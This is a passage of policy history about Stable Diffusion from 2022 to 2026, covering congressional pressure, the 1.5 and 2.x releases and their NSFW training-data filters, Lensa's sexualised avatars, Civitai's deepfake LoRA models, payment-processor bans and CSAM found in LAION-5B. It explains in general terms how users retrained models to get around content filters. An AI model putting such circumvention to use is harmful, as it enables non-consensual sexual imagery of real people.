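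Neither office seems to have answered Eshoo in public. On 18 October she wrote to both again, this time about biosecurity, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI* (2022), which mentions no reply to her first letter. She warned that people could use AI designed to find new medicines to create lethal molecules. She cited her letter about Stable Diffusion as an earlier example of the harm that comes from releasing models without safeguards.

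Eshoo's second letter used the image generator as an example in a larger argument about dangerous AI. She pursued that larger argument in legislation too, and Vote Smart lists a later bill on AI and biosecurity that she introduced with Representative Dan Crenshaw. "Dual-use" also became a standard word for open models in US policy. A speaker in CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* said that a presidential order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights" for what most people call open-source models. There is no evidence that the officials who wrote the order took the word from Eshoo, and export lawyers had used it for decades.

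Almost four years later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department did impose export controls on two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but these were language models that Anthropic had kept on its own computers. Four members of Congress asked for the legal basis and worried about a significant new precedent, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In a later letter quoted by CyberScoop, senators wrote as if the controls had ended and noted that shares in a Chinese AI company had nearly doubled while they were in force. Eshoo's proposal would also have risked sending people to foreign models, and the model at issue in 2022 was already made by a foreign company.

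### Why Stability AI held back version 1.5

The public had version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, and users expected 1.5 soon after it. By October some were complaining that Stability AI had promised it for weeks. Mostaque explained the delay in a spoken session with users, which survives in a lightly edited transcript, imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. (The transcript's file name gives the date as 10 October 2020, but he discusses events of autumn 2022, so the year is probably a slip.)

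He gave several reasons unrelated to Congress. The developers had asked for more time because of "edge cases of danger", which he did not describe. Lawyers were also helping to move the project from CompVis, the university research group that had run it, to Stability AI, which he said "certainly cost us a lot of money".

The third reason was technical. Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP to interpret prompts. Stability AI had found that the generator recognised artists whose work was not in its training pictures, and traced this to CLIP, which had learned about them from OpenAI's data. Stability AI had therefore spent weeks investigating what the model had learned. This also matters for filtering, because part of the system may still recognise what pictures showed after a developer removes them from the training data.

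Mostaque also said that the company had to release image generators responsibly or things would get "very messy", and he gave Eshoo's letter and unspecified "European Parliament actions" as examples of what he wanted to avoid. Later a user asked how anyone could be sure that Stability AI would not close its models, as OpenAI had. Mostaque answered that the company had held back only this class of model, partly "because you have frickin Congresswoman petitioning to ban us by the NSA".

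Mostaque's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a legislator influenced a release. He named her, gave her letter as a cause, and was obviously annoyed, so he was not trying to sound responsible for the press. But his audience was impatient, and a hostile politician was a convenient excuse. The letter was also only one of four reasons he gave, and he did not say how long the delay would have been without it.

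Mostaque made the letter sound worse than it was. Eshoo had asked two officials to investigate export controls and had not requested a ban. The "NSA" in the title of her announcement was the National Security Advisor, but most people know the initials as the National Security Agency's, and several users seem to have thought she had reported Stable Diffusion to an intelligence agency. The misunderstanding probably made the threat feel larger, which may have influenced Stability AI's response.

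Daniel Jeffries, Stability AI's chief information officer, gave a more polished account in an October blog post. He wrote that regulators and the general public had both told the company to pay more attention to security so that people would not use Stable Diffusion to break the law or hurt others. He added that people inside the company shared this concern, and warned that open-source AI might not survive if developers ignored reasonable complaints. By this account, the pressure was both reputational and legislative. "Regulators" was a loose term, however, because the best-known official critic was a single legislator with no power to regulate the company.

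Neither man said that version 1.5 was more dangerous than 1.4. Mostaque told users that it was not a big improvement, so the delay did the company little harm. It would also have protected hardly anyone, because anybody who wanted to make a fake nude could keep using 1.4. The company had more to gain with officials, because it could now tell them that it had slowed down.

Mostaque's views on filtering had hardly changed. He told the same users that a model should be able to make anything legal, and that ethics varied too much from place to place for his company to police. He thought developers should take "some steps" against illegal pictures, but said users could train back in anything missing from the training data. He recalled that before all the company's filters were in place, prompts for artistic images of women often produced topless figures, and said this was "not what people wanted".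 This was consistent with the reason the company gave in August for the output filter.

### Runway publishes the model

On 20 October the software company Runway put version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face before Stability AI had released it. The history of the model's page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (Hugging Face, 2022), dates the first files to that day and shows the same licence as before. Runway employed Patrick Esser, one of the two lead developers of Stable Diffusion, so it had as good a claim as anyone to have made the model.

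Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down. Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote in a public notice, *Legal issue(s)*, that Stability AI considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what the two companies had agreed. It left the model up with a warning, reserved the right to disable it, and invited both sides to explain themselves publicly.

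Runway's chief executive wrote that version 1.5 continued research that Esser and Robin Rombach had published the year before, that its licence allowed the release, and that there had been no breach. He also thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". The phrase delighted onlookers because it described Stability AI, which considered itself the owner of Stable Diffusion, as a donor of computing power. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

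Stability AI complained about ownership. It may also have been worried about safety, as Jeffries wrote, but Hugging Face had no obvious rule that let one developer have another's model removed as unsafe. The licence did not fully settle the dispute, because it let people pass on a version they had but did not oblige anyone to publish a new one. One user argued that it did settle it, since it let anyone share models built from earlier versions, but the question was whether Runway needed Stability AI's consent. Stability AI dropped the complaint without answering that question.

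Mostaque had told users days earlier that Stability AI's own developers had contracts allowing them to release any model they worked on, so that "legally, we can't stop them". Esser, a lead developer, worked for Runway and presumably had no such contract. Still, Stability AI had presented these contracts as its guarantee of openness, and then tried to stop Runway from publishing.

Stability AI and Runway had the same model in the same month and access to the same newspaper reports of misuse, yet Stability AI hesitated to release it while Runway published it. This suggests that general public alarm was not enough to stop a release. Eshoo's letter named Stability AI and Mostaque but never mentioned Runway, which fits the idea that pressure works best on the company it names. But Runway had another motive to publish, since Stability AI was about to take over a project that Runway had helped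 to create. Brooks (2023) told the Senate on Stability AI's behalf that the company took over "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. After that, no partner could publish a version before Stability AI did.

Many users in the Hugging Face thread blamed Eshoo for the delay. One promised not to vote for her, and another wrongly claimed that Congress was already deciding whether Stable Diffusion was a security risk. The users were guessing from articles they had read. Mostaque's remarks show that they were partly right, but they ignored the lawyers, the transfer of the project and the trouble with CLIP.

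Other users sided with Stability AI. One warned that Runway might have destroyed any future for open-source AI by publishing 1.5, because lawmakers would now step in. By then the press was mentioning the letter when it introduced the company. Mostaque appeared on a New York Times podcast, *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?*, the day after Runway's release, and the programme notes listed Eshoo's announcement first among the further reading.

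Stability AI also had a commercial reason to filter, regardless of Eshoo's letter. Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* argued in late October that the company might have to filter if it wanted revenue, because businesses would not buy software that could cause harm. By then, Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, had over a million registered users, and the company was planning to sell to businesses. Khurana, Eshoo's critic, pointed out that the version other companies paid to connect to already restricted harmful content.

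Stability AI had been reluctant to publish version 1.5, which its chief executive thought was only slightly better. Once released, it was as hard to withdraw as the version released in August. In September 2024 David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee that companies such as Hugging Face had still not taken down versions of 1.5, Axios (2024) reported. He objected to the model's training data.

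### Whether to blame users or developers

Eshoo wanted the government to deal with companies that released unsafe models, while Ryan Khurana wanted it to deal with the people who misused them. Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, when he wrote the Foundation for American Innovation piece. He therefore had a business interest in the outcome, though his argument does not depend on it.

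Khurana argued that every general-purpose tool has some bad uses. He said nobody restricts the internet in advance because criminals might build websites, or blames Photoshop for what people make with it. He thought that unless a tool's maker intended it for harm, the law should only punish people after they use it to break the law. He added that the First Amendment protects much offensive and pornographic speech, and that people had built many new products on Stability AI's service in under two months. He also thought better AI would help detect fakes and illegal pictures.

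This is a good answer to Eshoo's complaints about propaganda and violent pictures, most of which are legal. It is much weaker on sexual pictures of children, which he did not mention even though they were the most serious harm in her letter. He also did not mention Mostaque's Discord message, the closest thing she had to evidence of intent. The message is far from proof that the company built the model to cause harm, but a reply to her letter should have addressed it.

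The comparison with Photoshop is also flawed because, as a user in the Hugging Face thread noticed, Photoshop blocks the editing of banknote pictures. Its maker built this restriction into a general-purpose tool to prevent one crime, counterfeiting, and most people never found out. The restriction is easier to design than a filter for fake nudes because software can detect a pattern printed on banknotes, while no pattern in a picture shows whether the person in it consented.

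Casper and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They held both Stability AI and OpenAI responsible. They gave OpenAI credit for its precautions, but said it had also shown that such a generator was possible and published a paper with many of the details. Less than five months later, anyone could download a rival without those protections. OpenAI's long risk document had hardly considered this possibility, although other developers had already imitated GPT-3.

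They proposed three conditions for releasing such systems. A developer should build a model for a narrow purpose and make it hard for users to retrain it for another. The developer should limit who can use the model, and treat published details as a form of access, because a rival can work from them. The developer should also set out all the foreseeable harms and benefits and show that the benefits are greater. Stable Diffusion fell far short of the first condition, because a user could teach it a particular person's face from three to five photographs with a method called DreamBooth.

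Their case against OpenAI depends on how much DALL-E 2 influenced Stable Diffusion. They called Stable Diffusion a copycat and wrote that Stability AI had confirmed DALL-E 2 as a main source of inspiration. But according to Runway's chief executive, the research and code behind Stable Diffusion were already public in 2021, before OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2 to anyone outside the company. So OpenAI probably made it easier for an open rival to find money and users, but the method would have been available even if OpenAI had published nothing.

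Stable Diffusion came from a university group, a software company and a start-up. Mostaque said training it took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, at about $4 an hour, or some $600,000. Casper and colleagues argued that regulators should concentrate on the companies that invent such systems, because there are few of them and they need enormous resources. That is sensible for inventions that only a giant company can make, but Stable Diffusion was not one of them.

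One reader answered that creative tools do have social value, especially for amateurs who cannot pay for commercial services. This reader wanted to deal with the harms through legislation and law enforcement rather than by "strangling the technology in the crib". Casper and colleagues had already partly answered this argument by noting that police had told victims of sexual deepfakes simply to go offline, since a law that punishes users afterwards offers little protection if nobody enforces it.

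By October 2022 much of this was too late for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nobody could narrow its purpose or limit access to it, as Casper and colleagues accepted, so the only remedies left were punishing users and removing pictures, whatever one thought of Khurana's reasons. But the release had caused this lack of other remedies, which therefore does not show that the release was right. The choice was still open for the next model. Casper and colleagues thought even a delay was worthwhile, because it would give safety work and regulation time to catch up. Delaying version 1.5 could not do this, because an almost equally good model was already available to everyone.

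### Laws under way in 2022

Lawmakers elsewhere were also deciding whether to impose legal duties on users or developers. None of the main measures of 2022 named DALL-E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and most were under way before the public could use any of the three.

The European Union was negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. That draft already required people who published deepfakes to disclose that the content was artificial. On 6 December 2022 the member states' governments agreed on a position that added rules for general-purpose AI, including open-source systems. The rules would apply to systems that could be used for high-risk purposes such as hiring or policing, unless the developer's instructions forbade all such purposes. The high-risk list did not include making fake nudes. Mostaque did not say which "European Parliament actions"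 worried him, but the Parliament was still working on its own version of the Act, which it adopted in June 2023.

Britain moved to punish the people who share such pictures. In July 2022 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, advised making it a crime to share fake intimate images of someone without their consent, and on 25 November the government promised to do so. The proposed law was close to what Khurana wanted and would have required nothing of Stability AI.

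A US law passed in March 2022 let people sue anyone who shared intimate pictures of them without their consent. It took effect on 1 October, while Stability AI was holding back version 1.5. The law did not mention computer-made fakes, so a woman whose face someone had put on a generated body could not be sure that it covered her.

China made companies responsible for policing generated content. Its rules on "deep synthesis", a broad term for generated or altered text, sound and pictures, required services to verify their users' identities and label generated material that might mislead people. Services that let users edit faces or voices had to tell them to get consent from the person whose face or voice they were editing. Companies also had a legal duty to filter both prompts and outputs. The authorities issued the final rules in late 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The first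 draft dates from January 2022, three months before OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2, so it cannot have been a response to that summer's outcry over image generators.

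## November and December 2022: Stable Diffusion 2.0 drops sexual images and users object

None of these laws required Stability AI to keep sexual pictures out of its training data, but the company did so for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released on 24 November 2022. Version 1.4, published three months earlier, had come with an output filter that users could switch off. Many users were angry about the change. Thirteen days after releasing 2.0, Stability AI released version 2.1, which used a much looser filter on the training data.

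### How strict the filter was

For version 2.0, the developers selected images from LAION-5B that an automatic scorer had rated as good-looking, then removed adult content with LAION's NSFW filter, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Stability AI could use this filter because LAION had already published it, whereas OpenAI had built its own classifiers for DALL-E 2.

LAION's classifier is a small neural network that converts a picture's CLIP vector into a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (NSFW), as NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* explains. The developers choose a cut-off and discard every picture that scores above it.

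Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off for version 2.0 as 0.1 and calls it "conservative". That cut-off removes every picture that scores 0.2, although about 800 in every 1,000 of those pictures are harmless if the scores are accurate.

The developers made version 2.1 by training 2.0 further. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry based on the model card, lists 55,000 more training steps with the old cut-off and then another 155,000 with a cut-off of 0.98. In the example above, the new cut-off would keep all 1,000 pictures, including the 200 unsafe ones. The table applies both cut-offs to invented scores.

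| Picture | Invented score | Version 2.0 (cut-off 0.1) | End of training for 2.1 (cut-off 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain lake | 0.01 | Kept | Kept |
| Portrait of a woman in an evening dress | 0.15 | Removed | Kept |
| Family on a beach | 0.40 | Removed | Kept |
| Painted nude in a museum | 0.90 | Removed | Kept |
| Pornographic photograph | 0.99 | Removed | Removed |

The looser filter applied only to the end of the training. Version 2.0 had taken 1.69 million steps, each an adjustment of the model's weights after a batch of pictures, so the last 155,000 steps were about 8% of version 2.1's total. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 steps with the looser cut-off for a variant for smaller pictures, which is about 14% of that variant's total. The change is easy to miss because the training data section of Microsoft's entry still gives the cut-off as 0.1,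 apparently copied from version 2.0.

Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had changed the filter because the strict version had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better than its predecessor at buildings, interiors and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote, adding that the new setting still removed adult content and made fewer mistakes. That description was generous, because the new filter kept any picture that the classifier was less than 98% sure was adult content. The company did not publish how much nudity had come back.

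OpenAI had faced a similar problem when its filter removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men. It kept the filter and gave the remaining pictures more weight, while Stability AI loosened its filter and trained the model a little longer. Stability AI was one of the few developers in 2022 to admit plainly that it had changed a filter because of public reaction, in this case a demand for less filtering.

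Stability AI did not treat the filter as sufficient, even for sexual content. On the project's code page, it advised against using the model in products or services "without additional safety mechanisms".

### Why artists' names stopped working

Users were at least as upset that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt did very little in version 2.0. Many had used the phrase with earlier versions because the name of Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, reliably produced dramatic pictures. "What did you do to greg," one user asked on the project's Discord server. Rutkowski had told Forbes he found it "terrifying" to see more AI pictures under his name than paintings of his own, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022).

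Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data. Mostaque denied it, saying "There has been no specific filtering of artists here" in The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). He attributed the change to a new text encoder, the part of the system that converts a prompt into numbers for the generator. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data with support from Stability AI.

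An encoder learns names from captions. If it has processed thousands of captions that pair "Greg Rutkowski" with glowing castles and dragons, it converts his name into numbers that steer the generator towards those subjects. If it has processed only a few, the numbers give little guidance, and the generator cannot connect the name with his paintings even if they are in its own training data. *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, published by The Decoder, quotes a message in which Mostaque wrote that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. The new encoder therefore also made it harder to produce convincing pictures of celebrities, a change critics had wanted since August.

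The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* said instead that Stability AI had deleted the names of famous modern artists from the captions and removed most pictures of celebrities. It offered no evidence, and the model card lists no such step, so Mostaque's account is more likely. But the encoder may not explain the whole loss. Version 2.1 used the same encoder, yet Stability AI said that it handled art styles much better and that many old prompts worked again. The strict filter probably caused some of the loss too, since a classifier that discards portraits in evening dress will also discard a lot of paintings.

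It is less certain whether Stability AI wanted to make artists harder to copy. When The Verge asked whether the company was trying to reduce its legal risk, Mostaque did not answer. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, called that motive "a reasonable assumption". The Algorithmic Bridge also thought the company wanted to avoid lawsuits, and argued that it would have protected artists from the start if it had cared about them. Mostaque also had a technical reason. When version 2.0 came out, he explained that nobody knew what was in the data behind OpenAI's CLIP, and he hoped that a public dataset would give the company more control over later versions. It would also let the company offer artists an opt-out, which he said future versions would include. Brooks told the Senate that Stability AI had received more than 160 million opt-out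 requests by July 2023.

### The charge of censorship

Users complained that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model, a gaming term for deliberately weakening something. One wrote on Reddit that removing NSFW images was "censorship" and went against the spirit of open source, because the choice belonged to the user. OpenAI and Midjourney had already faced the same charge, but it was more awkward for Stability AI because its chief executive had called OpenAI's restrictions "paternalistic" three months earlier.

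The complaint has some force. A company that promises an open tool and then removes part of what it can draw is deciding for all its users, including painters of nudes and people who make legal pornography. But "censorship" is a strong word for leaving something out of a free product when the earlier versions remain available. Other users pointed this out at the time, including one who told people on Reddit not to panic, because they would soon be able to make naked pictures of their favourite celebrity with version 2.0 and "anyway you already can" with the old one. This was true, and it meant that the filter had not stopped people from making such pictures.

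Mostaque answered that users could retrain the model. He compared it to a pizza base that people could add their own toppings to, and said, as OpenAI had, that adding material to a model was much easier than removing it. The Algorithmic Bridge doubted that ordinary users could retrain the encoder, because they lacked computing power comparable to Stability AI's 5,408 Nvidia A100 chips. One of its readers expected that only companies could afford serious retraining and that they would charge for the results.

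Other users liked parts of the release. Some praised a new feature that used the depth of an existing picture to guide a new one, and some found the model better at following prompts. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge disliked losing NSFW pictures but was glad that artists' names no longer worked in prompts, because this might make laws against the technology less likely.

### Why Stability AI removed the pictures

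Mostaque explained on Discord that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model," so the company had to get rid of one or the other. A generator trained on family photographs and pornography can combine the two into sexual pictures of children, and users of an open model can switch off any check on prompts or finished pictures. Removing children would have made the model useless for family scenes and picture books, so the company removed the pornography. According to The Decoder, Mostaque said no critic had given him a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that contained both.

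This argument is good, but it was just as good in August, when Stability AI published a model that contained both, so it cannot by itself explain why the company acted in November. By then Mostaque had named Representative Eshoo's letter as one reason for delaying version 1.5. Her most serious allegation was that people were probably using the model to make sexual pictures of real children, the danger Mostaque now gave as his reason.

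The developers had to settle the filter before training began. The model card lists 256 A100 chips and 200,000 hours of computing, or about 33 days if every chip ran without a break, so training must have started by about 22 October to finish by the release date. That latest start date is a month after Eshoo's letter, so she could have influenced the decision. But the developers may have begun much earlier, and Mostaque does not seem to have mentioned her when he explained the filter.

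Investors and customers may have mattered too. Stability AI had just raised $101 million and wanted to sell to businesses. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that it depended on investors and planned to work for companies that worried about their reputations, while Midjourney lived on subscriptions and had to please its users. The reader added that Midjourney could block prompts, so it had less need to filter its training data. This was one person's opinion, but the comparison makes sense and would explain why the two companies responded differently to similar complaints.

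There is little reason to doubt that Mostaque was worried about child abuse images. An accusation that the model produced them was also the one most likely to bring in legislators and frighten off customers, so all these motives favoured the same filter. Version 2.1 is harder to reconcile with his rule, because the company raised the cut-off to 0.98 and let a good deal of mild nudity back into training data that also included pictures of children. Although it never said so, the company presumably judged that the most explicit pictures were the real danger.

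### Lensa's portraits

Older versions of Stable Diffusion continued to cause problems in other companies' products. In late November 2022 Prisma Labs added a feature called Magic Avatars to Lensa, its photo-editing app. Customers uploaded ten to twenty selfies, and the app trained a copy of Stable Diffusion on them to make stylised portraits. Lensa became one of the most popular apps of December, but many women found that their portraits showed them undressed.

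Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, got 100 portraits of herself. In 16 she was topless, and in another 14 she wore very skimpy clothes and struck sexual poses. Her male colleagues were shown as astronauts and explorers. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and a white female colleague got far fewer sexualised pictures. The test involved only a few people, but its results fit the bias that Schramowski and colleagues had measured in Stable Diffusion.

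Prisma Labs replied that sexualised portraits appeared occasionally for all genders, and blamed the unfiltered web data behind Stable Diffusion. This suggests that it used one of the first versions, because the developers of 2.0 had filtered their data. The company said it was also building a filter to blur nude pictures. In this case the criticism came before the announcement of a filter, but only by days or weeks. Prisma Labs ran the generator on its own computers, so it could have checked the finished pictures from the start. Both kinds of filter work best for customers like these, who were not trying to make nudes.

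### Kickstarter suspends Unstable Diffusion

Unstable Diffusion, the community that made pornography with Stable Diffusion, wanted a generator without restrictions, unlike version 2.0, so it decided to break away from Stability AI and train its own. In December it asked the public for money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* quoted its pitch, which described a grassroots effort "to reject the limiting rules of corporate AI companies". The campaign also promised a model that would be better at human anatomy, a weakness of version 2.0.

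According to CBR, 867 people had pledged $56,177 by the time Kickstarter suspended the campaign. The group received none of that money. *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, a post by darjr on a role-playing game forum, includes a copy of the message in which Kickstarter told backers that it had cancelled their pledges. Kickstarter listed its general grounds for suspending projects but did not say which one applied.

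Kickstarter's public statement of 21 December, *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, gave more detail about who had influenced the company. It said that many creators on the site were "understandably concerned" about AI art, and that staff had spent several days reading their feedback and consulting an advisory council. The statement did not mention pornography, but it said Kickstarter would now consider whether a project copied artists' work, including work used in training data without their consent, and whether it put anyone at risk of harm.

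Kickstarter's first test would count against almost any project that used Stable Diffusion, including version 2.0, because artists had not consented to their work being used to train that version either. The suspension is therefore good evidence that artists could put pressure on a funding site, but weaker evidence that the site objected to sexual pictures. Kickstarter also warned that its decisions might change. Unstable Diffusion blamed opponents of AI art, saying they were sending false reports about it to Kickstarter, Patreon and Discord.

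The suspension cost the group a source of money, but its members could still use the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which no funding site could withdraw.

### What Stability AI told Congress in 2023

Stability AI described its safeguards to Congress twice in 2023. In May it gave a House committee a short statement, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, which mentioned the licence but no filter against sexual images. The hearing was about artists and copyright, which probably explains the omission.

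In July, Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the company removed unsafe images from the training data for versions of Stable Diffusion "developed exclusively by Stability AI". He said this could help prevent users from generating harmful images. The company's apps and paid service also blocked unsafe prompts and pictures.

The model cards support the first statement for versions 2.0 and 2.1, with two reservations. The filter they describe was for sexual material, but "unsafe" could suggest that it also covered violence. Brooks also did not mention that the company had loosened the filter after two weeks.

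The word "exclusively" left out versions 1.4 and 1.5, which Stability AI had developed with others and whose developers had not removed the NSFW pictures. A senator who did not know this history could easily have taken the sentence to cover the versions of Stable Diffusion that people were using. In the winter of 2024–25, version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, and the filters on Stability AI's own services did not affect those copies.

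### Retraining becomes cheap

As Mostaque had predicted, users customized the model themselves. The website Civitai opened in November 2022, the same month version 2.0 was released, for people to share their own variants of image generators. Many of these variants each produced pictures of a particular real person.

Most of them used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which made retraining much cheaper. A layer of a generator stores its weights in a grid of numbers, W. Ordinary retraining can change every number in the grid. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner grids, B and A, whose product it adds:

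new weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes 16,000 numbers to train, or 1.6% as many as in W. The user can share B and A as a small file, and other people can add them to their own copies of the generator. They can also add several such pairs at once, such as one for a person's face and another for a sexual pose.

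*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) tried to count the variants that depict real people, starting with public data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439 of these models by the end of 2024, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. LoRAs made up 80% of the models. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person, and one video tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

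"Celebrity" was a loose term on Civitai. More than a thousand of the models had tags that mentioned Instagram, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. A small number of people uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded such a model, half had shared only one, while a single user had shared 975. They can't have done it for the money, because tips for all the models together came to about $1,500.

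The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two families of generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open model, in August 2024. The researchers left out rarely used variants, and on Civitai looked only at LoRA files. They sorted the remaining 15,349 models by hand, using the models' names and descriptions.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
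|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of those that depict women | 95% | 97% |

Women were the subjects of 96% of the variants that depicted real people. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. The study found no sign that any of the people had consented.

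The study counts models, and nobody knows how many pictures people made with them or how many were sexual. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures. They checked the models' tags instead, and found "sexy" on 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models, "nude" on 0.2% and "nsfw" on 0.1%. Those figures probably understate the sexual uses, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. But some fans surely wanted pictures that weren't sexual, such as an actress in a spacesuit. The 96% counts a woman with ten models ten times, so it is not the share of women among the people depicted.

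Hawkins and colleagues did not compare filtered and unfiltered generators either, so their study is not a direct test of the filter in version 2.0, but it does reveal a gap in the reasoning behind that filter. A model of someone's face requires only ordinary photographs, which no pornography filter would remove. The nudity can come from another file or from an older version of the generator. Training-data filters made unwanted nudes, like those some Lensa customers received, less likely, but they could do little to stop a user who was willing to spend 15 minutes getting around them.

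The websites that hosted the models had more control. Civitai barred sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could produce them, as long as the sample pictures were decent. This weak rule for adults was a choice, since Civitai was able to enforce a stricter one for children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and the researchers found no model made for photorealistic pictures of minors.

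### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai changed that rule in May 2025, after a dispute over credit cards. The technology news site 404 Media had been reporting since 2023 that people used Civitai's models for fake pornography. *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, an early 404 Media article, pointed out that the payment company Stripe handled Civitai's payments while refusing to serve the adult industry. Civitai changed little for well over a year afterward.

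In the spring of 2025 payment companies began to put more pressure on Civitai. The site banned several kinds of extreme content, including incest and self-harm, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped creators from earning money from pictures of real people and made those pictures harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, which Civitai has not named. On 20 May the site announced that it would stop taking cards three days later. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users would then be unable to start memberships or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating pictures. The processor stopped handling payments a day early and without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, and the site hurried to set up payments by cryptocurrency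 and bank transfer.

On 22 May Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, sexual or not. The ban covered drawings of Indiana Jones, because he looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the site had to complete it that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and an American law against non-consensual intimate imagery that the president had signed days before.

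Legislative pressure played a part, but the payment companies set the deadline. They could cut off most of Civitai's income at once, which no journalist and few legislators could do. The ban they obtained was also broader than a law against sexual fakes would require, and it removed even models made for respectful portraits of a favourite actor. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return.

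The ban caused inconvenience. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, quoted a prolific maker of fake pornography who complained on the messaging app Telegram about losing the models. Others had started copying the models as soon as Civitai mentioned pressure from payment companies, and more than 100 people joined a Discord server to do so. Maiberg expected the setback to be temporary. He also doubted that Civitai could keep out new models of private people, because software cannot recognise a face it has no record of.

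404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the archivists soon uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, a stricter rule than Civitai's old policy. Hawkins and colleagues had searched both sites in late 2024 and found almost 200 models of real people on Hugging Face and nearly 1,900 on Civitai. The difference apparently had less to do with the stricter rule than with where people were used to looking for models.

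In October 2025 Civitai regained credit card payments, but only on Civitai Green, a version of the site without NSFW pictures that it turned into a separate platform (Civitai, 2025). The main site kept its legal pornography, and users needed a different kind of Buzz to generate it.

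## 2023 to 2026: laws against sexual images of real people and children

When Representative Anna Eshoo asked the White House to act against Stable Diffusion in September 2022, she thought people were probably using it to make sexual pictures of real children, but she had no case to cite. Evidence came in October 2023, when the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online, reported that a month of AI-generated pictures from a single dark-web forum included 2,978 that broke British law.

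From 2023 to 2026, American and European lawmakers concentrated on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and on nude or sexual pictures of real people who had not consented. They mostly left companies to deal with the violent, racist and stereotyped pictures that had drawn much criticism in 2022.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION had published the images' web addresses, not the images themselves. Anyone who downloaded the images to look for CSAM risked breaking the law. Thiel therefore sent PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, the addresses of the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe.

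To find images that investigators had not yet catalogued, Thiel searched the dataset for pictures whose CLIP vectors were close to those of the matches, and ran a classifier on the results. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked candidates.

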